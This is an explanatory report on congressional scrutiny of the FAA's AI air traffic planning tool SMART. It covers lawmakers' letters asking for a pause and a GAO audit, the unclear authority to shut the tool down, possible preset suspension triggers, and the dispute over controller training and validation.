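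### Outside audit and the power to stop

Twenty-three Democratic members of the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review SMART and the FAA's strategy for deploying it. Johnsson (2026), in *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool*, reports that they made the request on October 13 in a letter to Orice Brown, the acting head of the GAO. They wrote that frontline safety staff "apparently had little to no input" into the tool's development and had received limited training.

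It is unclear whether the GAO has agreed to do the review. An audit could be useful even if it comes late. The inspector general criticized how the FAA had introduced TBFM, partly for poor training and coordination, three years after that system had reached the 20 en route centers in the contiguous United States. Lawmakers have raised the same two issues about SMART within weeks of its launch.

An auditor would start with the approval documents. In the October letter, lawmakers asked whether the FAA had made a formal in-service decision, whether anyone had signed a safety risk management document, and whether the agency had skipped or shortened any of the usual steps to meet the launch date. They also asked whether the department had classified SMART as high-impact AI under the White House memorandum. The FAA could answer these questions without new research by sending the relevant documents,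 if they exist.

The classification also affects who can stop the tool, because an agency must stop using high-impact AI that does not meet the memorandum's requirements. Local managers can refuse individual recommendations, but this does not shut the system down everywhere when its forecasts have gone wrong. It is unclear which official has the authority to shut down SMART everywhere or what would trigger a shutdown.

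A provider can set triggers in advance for suspending a tool or switching it to a simpler rule. It might suspend a planning tool if accepted reroutes overload the same block of airspace twice in a week, or if a key weather feed is more than 15 minutes old. It could switch an arrival manager to first-come, first-served order when the number of unflyable landing orders passes a limit. Without agreed triggers, the decision to stop falls to managers who may have staked their reputations on the launch.

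Members of Congress can't stop SMART by writing letters. On the day of the launch, Representative Don Beyer's *Beyer Calls For Suspension Of AI System Deployed By FAA* (2026) called for the system's immediate suspension. Members asked for a pause in the October letter, but the FAA expanded the system a month later.

### The replies so far

The FAA's main answer is that people remain in charge. Bedford told Reuters that SMART would be "transformational" and that better tools lead to better decisions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *FAA asked to pause use of Washington-area flight management AI tool*. Phillip Buckendorf, the head of Air Space Intelligence, told NPR in October that "the AI does the math" and the human operator is "the decider".

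The critics accept that people make the decisions but doubt that those people are well placed to make them. According to the October letter, some frontline staff heard about the launch only days before it, and others did not hear about it at all. The lawmakers cite research on automation bias and point out that there is already a shortage of controllers. Mike O'Donnell, a former senior FAA official, told Ortutay and Funk that the FAA needs a way to "verify and validate" what the software produces.

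Both sides could be partly right. Three layers of review make it unlikely that an absurd recommendation will reach a pilot. They give less protection against a plausible but wrong forecast, because a local manager can see nearby traffic and staffing but has no second national forecast to check the first against. Training would help managers recognise situations the tool handles badly, if someone has already identified them.

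The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, has warned about staff shortages for more than a decade. Ortutay and Funk report those warnings but don't mention a union position on SMART. The claim that nobody consulted or trained controllers comes from members of Congress, who say they heard it from others. In his first statement, for example, Beyer says he "was informed" of it that day but doesn't name a source.

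By October 2, Beyer had had "a good conversation" with Bedford that eased some of his worries, according to Graham's *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (2026). But a week later he was one of the six representatives leading the letter that asked for a pause, according to Representative Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez, McClain Delaney, Beyer, Mfume, Subramanyam, and Elfreth Lead Calls to Pause* (2026). The conversation evidently had not settled the questions about testing and training.

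That letter set a deadline of October 19. Pope notes that the FAA's November 10 update, which announced the national expansion, did not address the letter's questions about safety testing and training. Twenty-four House Democrats led by Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the transportation committee, wrote on November 24 that they had "yet to receive any substantive information" showing that the FAA had properly validated SMART before expanding it. They asked for the validation data by November 30. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would respond to the lawmakers directly. It is unclear whether the agency has done so.
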